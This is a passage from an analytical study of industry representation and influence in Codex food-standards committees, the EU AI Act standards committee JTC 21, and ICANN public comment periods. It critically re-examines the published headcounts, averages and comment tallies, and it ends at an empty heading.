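The studies' results agree where they measured the same thing. For 2019, Russ and colleagues found that industry made up more than 40 per cent of all participants, and Silva and colleagues counted 153 industry participants out of 366, or 42 per cent. On the labelling committee that year, Russ and colleagues found that industry made up exactly a third of participants.

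A pooled share like this combines voting delegations with observers, so it would rise if trade associations sent more observers, even if no government changed its delegation. The table in Silva and colleagues is easy to misread because it lists industry's share of each country's delegation, but the 42 per cent average in its last row is industry's share of everyone present, including observers.

The 81 per cent figure is also easy to misread. It means that 30 of the 37 members that attended at least nine sessions had a private-sector delegate at least once. In one passage Silva and colleagues describe it as the private sector's share of delegation members, which would be nearly three times the 28.5 per cent that Boatwright and colleagues found.

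The 2021 nutrition paper states, probably through a similar slip, that 74 countries sent delegations in which at least half the members came from industry. Only about 68 delegations attended each year, and Silva and colleagues' yearly figures for the same five sessions show 24 countries sending such delegations, on 62 occasions in all. The 74 must be a count of delegations over all five years, about 22 per cent of the total. On the labelling committee, six delegations per meeting, or about 10 per cent, had at least half their members from industry.

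### Averages without the zeros

Silva and colleagues also give each country's average industry share over the period. Their yearly figures show that they averaged only the sessions at which the country had at least one private-sector delegate. Averaging over all the sessions a country attended gives quite different results.

| Country | Sessions attended | Sessions with industry delegates | Reported average | Average over all sessions attended |
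|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11 | 11 | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| France | 11 | 10 | 72.8% | 66.2% |
| Colombia | 11 | 6 | 63.9% | 34.8% |
| Canada | 11 | 2 | 36.7% | 6.7% |
| Italy | 11 | 1 | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Sudan | 10 | 1 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

With the zeros included, Germany overtakes France at the top, and Colombia loses nearly half its score. The reported averages are a valid measure of how large industry's share was when industry attended, but they cannot rank countries by how much industry took part, because a country with one industry delegate in one year can outrank a country that brought several every year. Leaving out zeros can only raise an average. The omission does not affect the 42 per cent, which Silva and colleagues calculated from the total number of people.

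Even the corrected averages give every session equal weight, whatever the size of the delegation. A country that sends one person can score only 0 or 100 per cent in that session. Pooling delegates across all sessions before calculating the percentage would stop a single delegate from counting as much as a team of 12.

### Industry people the lists do not identify

All these counts depend on delegates stating their employer. At the nutrition committee's 2019 session, 11 of Vietnam's 21 delegates had no organisation beside their names. Boatwright and colleagues searched the web and identified five of them as industry staff, which raised industry's total to 12. Five others remained unidentified, so industry's share of the delegation lay between 57 per cent, if none of them worked for industry, and 81 per cent, if all did. Silva and colleagues, who worked from the official documents, recorded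 35 per cent.

Some people's listed affiliations change between meetings. Silva and colleagues found a Russian delegate who represented a business federation in 2016 and the government from 2017 to 2019. A Brazilian delegate attended for the University of São Paulo in 2010 and again from 2015, and in between as an observer for the International Life Sciences Institute, which a former Coca-Cola executive founded. The delegate's CV showed institute membership since 2012, so a coder who relied on the participant list alone would have recorded an independent academic.

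The coding of organisations is just as uncertain. Silva and colleagues classed 13 observer organisations as scientific, including the World Sugar Research Organization, and said they could not always establish who funded such bodies. They also classed the American Oil Chemists' Society as scientific, yet elsewhere in the paper they count it as an industry representative. Moving all 13 to industry would raise its share of observer organisations from 60 to 79 per cent, but that is an extreme upper bound because the 13 include the International Organization for Standardization.

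Counting people also doesn't show how few companies may employ them. On the labelling committee, Coca-Cola had people in the delegations of 16 countries, Abbott in 17 and Nestlé in ten. Boatwright and colleagues think this suggests coordination across delegations, though the lists show only a common employer, not common instructions. Formula makers also work through an observer, the International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), a federation of 22 associations. Nestlé belonged to all 22 when Silva and colleagues checked.

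### From seats to positions

A participant list, unlike a written response to a WHO consultation, does not record what anyone argued. Researchers have used the committees' working papers to study the arguments, and the balance between industry and its critics looks different in those papers than in the lists.

Russ and colleagues tabulated who took which side in six disputes over follow-up formula, using papers from the 2018 and 2019 sessions. Observers appear on the public-health side 17 times and on the industry side six times, although industry supplied about 70 per cent of observers. All 17 public-health appearances were by UNICEF, Helen Keller International, the World Public Health Nutrition Association or the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN). IBFAN credits its own advocacy for much of the improvement in Codex's baby-food standards.

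Silva and colleagues counted interventions differently and reached the opposite result. They report that only 11 observer organisations sent written comments at every stage of the review and that all of them represented industry, although the paper names only nine. Organisations that comment on everything, including technical detail, score highly on this measure, whereas health groups that concentrate on the most contested points score better on Russ and colleagues' measure. Neither measure counts arguments that industry made through governments.

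The 2021 nutrition paper allows a rough test of that last route, because it lists countries by the side they took and by whether their delegation included industry. On labelling requirements, 15 of the 21 listed delegations with at least one industry member took the commercial side (71 per cent), compared with eight of the 20 without one (40 per cent). These figures leave out Nepal and Tanzania, which the paper lists only by their civil society delegates. A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

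This is weak evidence that industry members sway their delegations. Countries that export formula have their own reasons both to bring companies and to oppose restrictions, and the test cannot separate those reasons from the companies' influence. Switzerland is an exception to the pattern. It is Nestlé's home country and its delegations averaged 59 per cent private-sector members, yet it argued for a ban on cross-promotion, the practice of packaging follow-up formula to look like infant formula.

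In 2019, after Australia proposed alternative wording and the chair asked for more discussion, Switzerland and ten other delegations gave way and agreed to drop the term "cross-promotion" in a spirit of compromise. Two of them, Burkina Faso and Mali, sent only ministry representatives that year, so no company employee in their own delegations changed their minds. Boatwright and colleagues could not get minutes of the sessions, so they could not tell who had persuaded whom.

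### Who raised items and who blocked them

The working papers also show, to some extent, who proposed what. New Zealand, a large exporter of milk powder, proposed the review of the follow-up formula standard in 2010. Two of the review's three co-chairs came from New Zealand and France, both leading formula producers. In the labelling committee, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay submitted the first discussion paper on front-of-pack labels in 2016, and a consumer group proposed a global standard at the same session. Costa Rica and New Zealand then chaired the working group.

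The 2016 agenda placed the labels under "Other Business and Future Work". The International Association of Consumer Food Organizations complained that many government nutrition specialists had stayed away because nothing on the agenda concerned nutrition. The official meeting report omitted the complaint. This resembles the nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz described, because a vague heading kept interested people away without anyone having to oppose them. But if the heading was a tactic, it failed, since the topic did become a formal work item.

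Blocking is harder to trace. The working group reported that 12 countries supported warnings on labels and 14, including the EU, did not, but it named few of them, so an analyst cannot match most of these positions to delegations with many industry members.

The outcome is the best available check on whether the headcounts reflect influence, but researchers disagree about it. Boatwright and colleagues concluded in 2024 that high-income countries, non-health ministries and corporations had disproportionately influenced the nutrition labelling guidelines. Shats, Berasi and colleagues (2025), in *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling*, called the same guidelines an important victory for public health. They acknowledge that the first working group had 14 food-industry observers and only four from consumer and health groups. But the committee rejected an EU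 proposal that labels be "non-discriminatory", a word industry groups had used to argue against warnings. It also stated that countries may make labels mandatory, and it changed a duty of "collaboration" with stakeholders to one of "consultation". Members of this team work at UNICEF, which had argued for health safeguards in the negotiations, so they are not neutral judges. However, anyone can check the changes in wording, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that the larger group got its way.

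### Companies as technical advisers

Codex defends industry participation by saying it needs people who know how food is made. On its page about observers, it argues that it would have little authority if it did not welcome contributions from technical bodies, industry and consumer associations. Governments give a similar reason for including companies in their delegations. *Who influences nutrition policy space using international trade and investment agreements?* reports that governments regularly invite private-sector representatives to join as technical advisers.

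Some of the evidence fits. Of the five private-sector people who attended all 11 nutrition sessions, three came from suppliers of vitamins, other ingredients or laboratory tests, such as DSM and Merck. Industry's share of delegates was also higher on the nutrition committee, which sets the composition of products, than on the labelling committee. However, commercial stakes would also produce this pattern, because decisions on composition directly affect what formula makers can sell.

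Industry was divided over protein levels in formula. Dairy producers wanted a higher maximum because formula with more protein uses more milk, while some other manufacturers favoured lower levels. The committee set the minimum for older infants at 1.8 grams per 100 kilocalories and cut the maximum from 5.5 to 3.0. Counting dairy and formula companies together as "industry" would hide this conflict, which matters because agenda capture requires one interest to prevail.

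Technical advice can come from an interested party. Several delegations and ISDI relied on recommendations by an expert group that the Early Nutrition Academy had coordinated. Nestlé, Danone, Abbott and other formula makers had helped fund the group's report, whose authors declared no conflicts of interest. Russ and colleagues accept that industry should supply data and expertise but want clear rules to keep it from steering the process. WHO is stricter. Under its constitution, delegates to its governing assembly should preferably come from national health administrations. At Codex, the list does not distinguish between an engineer who answers a question about test methods and a lobbyist who drafts the country's position.

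## The European AI standards committee: two counts that disagree

Unlike Codex, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards does not publish the name and institution of everyone who attends its meetings, so researchers have to use other evidence to estimate which interests its members represent. Of the two existing estimates, one puts companies and consultancies at just over half of the members and the other at just under half.

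CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies, created the committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. Its main job is to support the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including some that employers, schools and courts use. Providers of these systems must manage risks, govern their data and allow human oversight, but the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how representative the data must be. In 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC to work out such details, and it amended the request in 2025, after the Act became law.

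The European Commission wants harmonised standards for the AI Act. These are European standards, and once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Companies may comply in other ways, but following the standard is the easiest. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so they will be checking it against a text that JTC 21 wrote. In February 2026 the Commission reported that it had not yet cited any standards for the Act.

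Experts join through a national standards body, which often charges a fee. In the committee's working groups, they speak for themselves or their employers and settle the text by consensus. Each national body agrees a position with its own members in a "mirror committee", then votes on the drafts and on strategy. Four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment have a legal right to take part and receive EU funding to do so, but they have no vote.

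### What the rules keep private

*Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, quotes the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct as committing participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others. In the Commission's longer quotation, the rule covers only information missing from the official minutes and lapses if the person consents. Members can therefore announce their own membership, and many do. Some participants read the rule more strictly. One, from a non-profit organisation, told the campaigners that they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

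A separate rule restricts working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) edits to inform outsiders about the committee, refers readers who want details of an ongoing project to their national standards body.

The Commission does not have the affiliations either. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested them in May 2025 under the EU's access-to-documents law, the Commission replied that it held no document containing them. A few of its officials can see JTC 21's membership list, but the list shows only which national body appointed each expert. A researcher who had the names could at least search for the experts' employers, as Boatwright and colleagues did for Vietnam's Codex delegates.

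### Counting members through LinkedIn

Corporate Europe Observatory first had to identify the people involved in the committee. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21" and recorded everyone who listed the committee on their profile. They added people whom others had clearly described in posts as involved, then a few more from conference biographies and similar pages. The final list had 143 people.

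| Category | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not itemised | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55 per cent. The report does not categorise the other 29, who might be civil servants, staff of standards bodies or people whose employer the researchers could not identify.

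The campaigners also counted representatives by firm, and found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Most European companies had one representative, though Philips and the testing firm DEKRA had two each. If all the remaining companies had one each, the Herfindahl index of the 54 company seats would be about 0.033, equivalent to about 30 companies with equal numbers of seats. On headcount alone, then, a few large firms do not dominate even the company side. Counting former employees would change this result somewhat, because six of the people on the list used to work for IBM.

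Self-reported membership can count people who are not on the committee and miss people who are. Someone may have left without updating a profile, or may sit only on a national mirror committee and mention JTC 21 because the work feeds into it. The researchers could not confirm every claim, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate. The researchers also saw "no reason to assume a bias" in who reports membership. This is optimistic, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee that writes the AI Act's standards, whereas a civil servant or trade union official gains little from it. Adding people whom colleagues had mentioned in posts probably also favoured the well connected.

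Researchers could test for this bias with capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. It needs a second, independently compiled list, for example from the programmes of standards conferences. Suppose that list had 60 names and 30 of them were also among the 143. The LinkedIn search would have found half of the people on the second list, which suggests a total membership of about 286. Repeating the calculation for each category would show whether the search had found company staff more often than academics. The two lists would not be fully independent, since people who speak at conferences also tend to post about them, so the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too small.

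### The committee's own questionnaire

On 14 March 2025, two months after the campaigners published their count, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire about members' nationality, gender and the interests they represent. A representative of the trade union confederation chairs the group. The results are on the same restricted platform as the membership list. According to the European Commission, they show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the committee's experts.

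The Commission did not publish how many people answered the questionnaire or the figure for each category. In January it had taken the opposite view, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants" while acknowledging that no official statistics existed. Its later position evidently rests on the questionnaire, so its reliability depends on the response rate.

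### How both counts can hold

The disagreement could come entirely from how the two counts classified consultants. The campaigners grouped consultants with companies because consultants do not have to declare who pays them, and insiders alleged that large firms hire them to speak in countries where the firms have no office. The questionnaire let members describe themselves, and a self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent". If seven of the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample had been classified as independent, companies and consultancies would have fallen to 71 of 143, a minority. Reclassifying all 24 would leave companies with 38 per cent, but some of the 24 are staff of Deloitte and Ernst & Young, who would be unlikely to call themselves independent.

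Small firms pose a similar problem. Small Business Standards, one of the four organisations with a right to take part, represents companies, but EU law classes it as representing an under-represented interest. Its respondents could therefore be counted under either heading.

The questionnaire results also depended on who chose to answer. Suppose a committee has 300 members, of whom 180, or 60 per cent, work for companies and consultancies. If 30 per cent of them reply and 60 per cent of the others do, there will be 54 replies from business members and 72 from others, so business will appear to be a 43 per cent minority. Such a gap in reply rates is plausible, because a trade unionist's group was asking about diversity and people who care about diversity had more reason to reply, but nobody outside the platform can check whether it happened.

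The two results may not be far apart. Even if LinkedIn had produced a random sample of 143 from a committee of 300, the 55 per cent would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the true share could be below half. Membership may also have changed between the two counts.

### Bounds on the industry share

An analyst can calculate lower and upper bounds on the share instead of choosing between the counts. The lower bound assumes that none of the members the campaigners failed to find works for a company or consultancy, and the upper bound assumes that all of them do.

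Both bounds depend on the size of the committee, which is uncertain. The Commission told the campaigners that more than 200 experts were involved, while the ITU puts the number above 300. If the committee has 300 members, the 78 known business members give a lower bound of 26 per cent. The campaigners did not count the other 65 people they found as business members, so at most 235 members could be from business, an upper bound of 78 per cent. But 29 of those 65 have no published category. If they could also be from business, only the 36 academics and campaigners are certain not to be, and the upper bound rises to 88 per cent.

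| Assumed size of committee | Lower bound | Upper bound, if the 29 are not business | Upper bound, if they might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 39% | 68% | 82% |
| 300 | 26% | 78% | 88% |

These ranges are too wide to show which side has the majority. They also assume that all 78 are members, and each mistaken claim of membership on LinkedIn would lower the bottom figure slightly. But both counts could be right if business had a slightly smaller share of the people the campaigners missed than of those they found. To be a minority of 300, business could have at most 149 members, so at most 71 of the 157 people the campaigners missed, or 45 per cent. That is ten points below its share of the people they found. In a committee of 200 the limit would be 21 of 57, or 37 per cent, which requires a larger difference.

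A headcount close to 50 per cent is in any case a poor test of capture, because few of the people listed do the work. An officer on one national AI committee told the campaigners that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

### One employer in several delegations

A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has an office. During meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands and making much the same point, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from one company, sitting in different national delegations, defending each other's comments.

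This is testimony, some of it anonymous, and no count supports it. If JTC 21 recorded employers, anyone could measure the pattern by listing the delegations in which each company appears, as Boatwright and colleagues did for Coca-Cola and Nestlé at Codex.

National mirror committees are easier to study because a few publish their members, and they matter more for the final vote. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry supplies more than half of the French and British committees and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one. Civil society has 4 per cent of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. These figures come from published lists and so avoid self-selection on LinkedIn. Whichever count of JTC 21 is right, business seems to have a majority where national positions take shape, at least in these three countries. Countries that publish their lists may differ from those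 that do not.

Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The company and the Irish standards body jointly hosted a JTC 21 plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the Turin plenary that November. A head of delegation must present the position that the national body has agreed, so the post does not give Microsoft a country's vote. But the Microsoft employee is present when the national body decides that position, and has had more time to prepare than most of the other participants.

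Small Business Standards, however, chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. The trade union confederation runs the inclusiveness group, and ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. Civil society members told the campaigners that their active participation was improving protections for fundamental rights. But civil society groups have far less money. The European Commission gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its standards work on all subjects. ECOS, the environmental organisation, has mostly only monitored the AI work.

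### Who supplies the first text

JTC 21 drew partly on international texts. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with the two main global standards organisations, ISO and IEC, that give some priority to international standards. In the progress chart that JTC 21's chair published in autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards under development were rated highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Seven of those international texts had a named editor. Six of the editors came from companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Counting seats on JTC 21 would not detect this channel of influence, because the editors did the work in another committee.

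The clearest case is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee edited both the international version and the corresponding item at JTC 21. Other experts objected that the standard deals with organisations, whereas the Act regulates products. The standard also counts risks to the organisation itself, and critics feared that a company could weigh harm to people's rights against lost profit.

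The committee did not adopt the companies' text. After an argument that delayed the work by more than a year, it agreed to review the standard line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission later ruled the international standard unsuitable for the purpose. Control of the first draft and of the editor's post was therefore not enough to decide the outcome on this item. Some interviewees suspected that large firms welcomed the delay because they prefer to keep standard-setting at the global level, where they face fewer critics. The evidence does not establish this, since a genuine disagreement about whether the text fitted the law would also have taken time.

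Because of the delays, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to speed up the drafting. Shorter deadlines favour experts who can respond to a new draft within days, which an organisation that relies on one part-time volunteer cannot do. Counts from early 2025 are therefore a weak guide to who shaped the later versions. To study those versions, a researcher would need the drafters' names and a record of whose comments they accepted, but the confidentiality rules cover both.

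### The case for industry's central role

The Commission does not regard a large industry presence as a fault. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that turning legal duties into technical specifications requires industry expertise. Companies are also the main users of harmonised standards, because the presumption of conformity gives them legal certainty, so the Commission finds it reasonable that they take an active part in writing the standards.

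Both arguments are sound for a standard on, say, how to measure a model's accuracy, but weaker for one on how much bias a high-risk system may have. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that harmonised standards had previously dealt with health and safety, and that the AI Act is the first law to use them to protect fundamental rights. Engineers at the companies concerned know how to detect bias in a dataset, but this gives them no special claim to decide how much is tolerable.

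The Commission's request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report how they have secured "appropriate representation and effective participation" of the relevant stakeholders, including small firms and societal groups, but it sets no numerical baseline. A critic can treat equal shares for each group as fair, while a defender can use the composition of other technical committees as the baseline. JTC 21 does well by the second standard, since the Commission says that societal organisations are clearly more numerous there than in work on other safety legislation.

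Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, which cover balance, conflicts of interest and transparency. The Commission answered that expert-group members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good reason to reject the conflict-of-interest rule, but publishing affiliations would exclude nobody. The Commission also objected that publication would first require an assessment of its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. The two organisations earn money from selling standards, so this concern makes more sense for drafts than for a list of employers.

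The European Commission's best answer to the charge of capture is that it can refuse to cite a standard. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, scope and structure. If JTC 21's work falls short, the Commission can consider writing its own specifications. The European Parliament and member states can object after citation. These checks apply to what the drafts contain, so an option that the working groups dropped early may never reach a reviewer. The Commission also accepts that it is not allowed to interfere with technical content as long as a standard meets the law's requirements.

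### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. The legal argument concerned two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court held that the Commission must closely monitor the development of harmonised standards. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission replied in February 2026 that a draft standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that the second judgment therefore does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas.

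In a letter of 30 April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work. But she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers minutes and lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had for demanding more openness.

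The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, its review of the finished standards was meaningful, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added several suggestions. Her office's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put that request in its headline.

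Both sides can quote the outcome, but it doesn't settle how many members work for industry. Anjinho was judging the Commission's conduct, and the summary contains no finding on that number. CEN and CENELEC could answer much of the question without naming anyone by publishing how many people received the 2025 questionnaire, how many replied, and how many chose each category. Listing consultants separately would show whether the "independents" account for the majority.

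## Consultations at ICANN and WHO: who responds and what is decided

Outsiders cannot see who drafted the standards at JTC 21 or what each expert asked for. Public consultations leave a better record, because respondents usually give a name and state a position. ICANN and WHO publish the responses they receive, so analysts can count who responded and check whether the decision matched what most respondents wanted. Organised campaigns, copied letters and respondents who do not reveal their funders make both calculations less reliable.

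### How ICANN consults

Each domain ending, such as .org, has one registry, which keeps the list of names with that ending and charges a wholesale price for each name. Companies called registrars sell the names to the public. ICANN chooses which general-purpose endings to add and signs a contract with the registry for each.

ICANN is a Californian non-profit corporation, and its Board has the final say. Three policy groups, which ICANN calls supporting organisations, send the Board recommendations on generic domain endings such as .com, country endings and network addresses. Advisory committees, including one for individual users, also give their views. But the policy groups do not write the contracts. In *ICANN, Inc*, Mueller (2009) points out that ICANN and the registries negotiate the critical details between themselves. He argues that the public can make its views known, but that ICANN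 has no members who could vote the Board out and no competitor that dissatisfied users could turn to.

ICANN also invites public comments on many proposals. Anyone may respond, and according to ICANN's *Public Comment* page, the period lasts at least 40 days, with some exceptions. Staff then summarise the submissions, and the group that opened the proceeding addresses them and proposes the next steps (ICANN, 2021). For a registry contract, ICANN's staff therefore negotiate the text and also summarise the objections to it.

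### The Berkman Center's test

*Public Participation in ICANN*, by Palfrey, Chen and colleagues at Harvard Law School's Berkman Center, was an early attempt to measure whether comments mattered. They downloaded about 100,000 messages from ICANN's mailing lists and online forums, covering the forums up to July 2003. One per cent of forum users contributed 35 per cent of the content, and on one open mailing list the top 1 per cent sent half of all messages.

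The researchers then chose four decisions, each meant to represent a type, and coded the forum comments on them as for, against or off-topic. When a decision had more than 400 comments, they coded a random sample. One decision concerned a proposal by VeriSign, the registry for .com and .net, to sell places on a waiting list for names that might expire. People had posted more than 850 comments on it. Palfrey and colleagues set aside the 144 from the most frequent posters and sampled 252 of the other 708. Of these, 205 opposed the plan and 23 supported it.

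| Proposal | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ending .coop, 2000 | 305 | 1 | Selected |
| New ending .law, 2000 | 158 | 1 | Failed the technical and financial review |
| New ending .geo, 2000 | 16 | 6 | Passed that review but not selected |
| JV Team's bid for .biz, 2000 | 1 | 4 | Selected |
| VeriSign's waiting list, 2002 (sample) | 23 | 205 | Approved |
| Internet Society's bid to run .org, 2002 | 4 | 2 | Selected |
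| Rival bid for .org by IMS/ISC, 2002 | 18 | 0 | Rejected |
| ICANN president's plan to restructure it, 2002 | 0 | 46 | Board went ahead with a modified plan |

Palfrey and colleagues concluded that comments for or against a proposal did not correlate strongly with the outcome. The Board's decisions matched the recommendations of policy groups and hired technical reviewers more closely, though not perfectly. For example, the rival bid for .org failed because it did not meet the standards of Gartner, the consultancy that assessed the bids.

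The finding rests on four decisions, and several of the tallies are tiny. Five comments on a .biz application are almost no evidence of public opinion, so the Board had little to follow. Palfrey and colleagues acknowledged this, and said the most glaring shortcoming of their work was that they had found no reliable way to assess participation through the supporting organisations. The Board's votes were little help in tracing influence, because it passed 597 of 723 resolutions without dissent and only ten of the 42 directors in ICANN's history had ever voted no.

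### The reply on ICANN's behalf

In *ICANN and the Virtues of Deliberative Policymaking*, Andrew McLaughlin defended ICANN, arguing that the researchers had looked in the wrong place because ICANN makes policy in its supporting organisations, where interested parties must argue with each other until they approach consensus. The forums were only an open archive of arguments, and nobody checked posters' identities or stopped them from posting repeatedly.

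He also objected to the choice of cases, arguing that three of the four applied existing policy instead of creating it. In 2000 the Board was implementing a decision to add a few domain endings, in 2002 it was choosing one of eleven bidders for .org, and the waiting list fell under existing rules for new registry services. Decisions like these produce winners and losers, who have good reason to send many comments to a forum. He said the 305 messages for .coop came from cooperative associations that had mobilised their members. He also said most of the debate over the fourth case, the restructuring of ICANN, had taken place in meetings, drafts and emails that the researchers had not examined.

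McLaughlin was right that a forum tally is not an opinion poll. He also suggested a better way to read comments, which is to weigh how persuasive they are, the facts they contain and the commenter's interests, as well as their number. His defence is weakest on the waiting list, because the Names Council, which led the policy group for domain names, had also recommended rejecting it, while listing conditions in case the Board disagreed. The 90 per cent opposition may overstate the public's dislike, since registrars stood to lose business from the list and had encouraged people to object. McLaughlin conceded that the Board had acted against the Council, which he considered the proper channel, and he blamed a breakdown in the old structure, which ICANN had since reformed.

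### A typical comment period

Very few comment proceedings attract much attention. ICANN's *Public Comment Trends Report* (2019), a staff analysis, covers 506 proceedings that closed between 2010 and 2018. The median number of submissions was between five and seven in most years, though it reached 9.5 in 2018. Thirty-three proceedings drew no submissions, while nine, or 2 per cent, drew a quarter of the total.

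Even that understates the concentration, because staff had first removed three proceedings as outliers. Two concerned .xxx, a domain ending for pornography, and drew more than 13,000 and 700 submissions, while the third, on services that hide the identity of a domain name's owner, drew over 11,000. If the remaining proceedings drew 6,839 submissions, these three account for nearly four fifths of the total. Staff also give two lower figures for the remainder, but only 6,839 fits their percentages. Any average for "participation at ICANN" therefore depends almost entirely on whether the analyst includes these three campaign-driven proceedings.

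Even a few submissions may represent a wide range of views. Staff point out that one submission may represent an organisation with hundreds of members, who may have debated and voted on the text. Staff did not sort the senders by sector, so their figures cannot show whether companies wrote most of the five to seven responses in a typical proceeding. An analyst could find this out from the published submissions. Proceedings with few responses may be better material for a study of agenda capture, since a handful of well-organised respondents can make up the whole record.

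### The .org price caps

In 2019 ICANN and the Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, renewed their contract. The old contract had capped the wholesale price of a domain name, allowing it to rise by at most 10 per cent a year. The new contract removed the cap but required the registry to give six months' notice of a rise in renewal prices, and owners could renew at the old price for up to ten years.

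The comment period ran from 18 March to 29 April, according to ICANN's *Proposed Renewal of .org Registry Agreement* (2019). Staff counted more than 3,200 submissions. Kevin Ohashi, who runs a technology review site, read them all for a blog post, *The Case for Regulatory Capture at ICANN* (2019). He found 3,252 (98.1 per cent) against removing the price caps and six in favour. These figures appear in *Responding to “The Case for Regulatory Capture of ICANN”*, an article on the Internet industry website CircleID, which misprints the share in favour as 0.02 per cent instead of about 0.2 per cent.

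#### The staff summary

Ohashi complained that staff had quoted two of the six comments in favour that he had found, but left out a joint letter against the change from NPR, the YMCA, AARP and other large non-profits. Zak Muscovitch of the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain name investors, wrote to the Board that the staff's analysis of the price caps did not mention the opposing views (Muscovitch, 2020).

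Staff prepared a similar report on the same day about .info, another domain ending that was losing its price caps. In *Staff Report of Public Comment Proceeding*, Weinstein (2019) summarised 514 submissions. He called the removal of the caps a primary concern and quoted ten passages against it and two for it, but did not say how many submissions took each side. The arguments against it were substantial. Several commenters said that owners had built their identity on a name and could not switch cheaply, so competition from other endings would not restrain the price. One asked for the economic reasoning behind the change.

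In his analysis, Weinstein then restated ICANN's case that more than 1,200 domain endings now competed, nearly all under a standard contract without price caps, and that notice periods would protect existing owners. He rebutted a suggestion that ICANN would profit from higher prices, pointing out that the proposed fee was a fixed 25 cents a year for each name. He did not address the cost of switching, which was the strongest objection to relying on competition. Readers of the report could learn what the objections were, but not how many people had made them or why ICANN found them unpersuasive.

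#### Campaign comments

The Internet Commerce Association had set up a web form that helped people write and send comments. Namecheap, a registrar, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the Board to reconsider the contract. ICANN's Ombudsman, Herb Waye, advised against reconsidering it and called many of the comments "more akin to spam" (Murphy, 2019, *.org price cap complaints more like “spam” says Ombudsman*, on the news site Domain Incite).

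Michael Karanicolas of Yale Law School replied in CircleID's *What Is the Purpose of ICANN's Comment Periods?* that nobody had alleged that bots sent the messages or that the named senders had not agreed to them. He thought the National Council of Nonprofits, which has 25,000 member organisations, had probably mobilised many of the respondents, and he regarded this as ordinary advocacy. He argued that discounting such comments would leave the process to ICANN insiders.

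Both men had a point, since domain investors pay renewal fees on many names and so had money at stake, and a form makes it easy for people with mild opinions to respond. But duplicates cannot explain a margin this large. If staff had discarded 95 per cent of the opposing comments, about 163 would have remained, compared with six in favour, and 96 per cent of the total would still have been opposed.

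Removing duplicates does not make the remaining commenters representative, because people who were content with the change had little reason to write. One reader of Murphy's article suggested that ICANN should have emailed the owners of .org names, whose number he put at ten million. A random sample of a few hundred would have measured the owners' opinion better than the 3,300 people who chose to comment.

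The six supporters pose the opposite problem. According to Domain Name Wire's summary of his post, Ohashi claimed that nearly all the supporters he could trace had ties to organisations that stood to gain. He named lobbyists for VeriSign or the Public Interest Registry, and members of Internet Society chapters. Greg Thomas, who wrote the CircleID article about the post and shared Ohashi's alarm about ICANN, objected that several of these affiliations were public and that the people were real experts.

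#### The decision and the review

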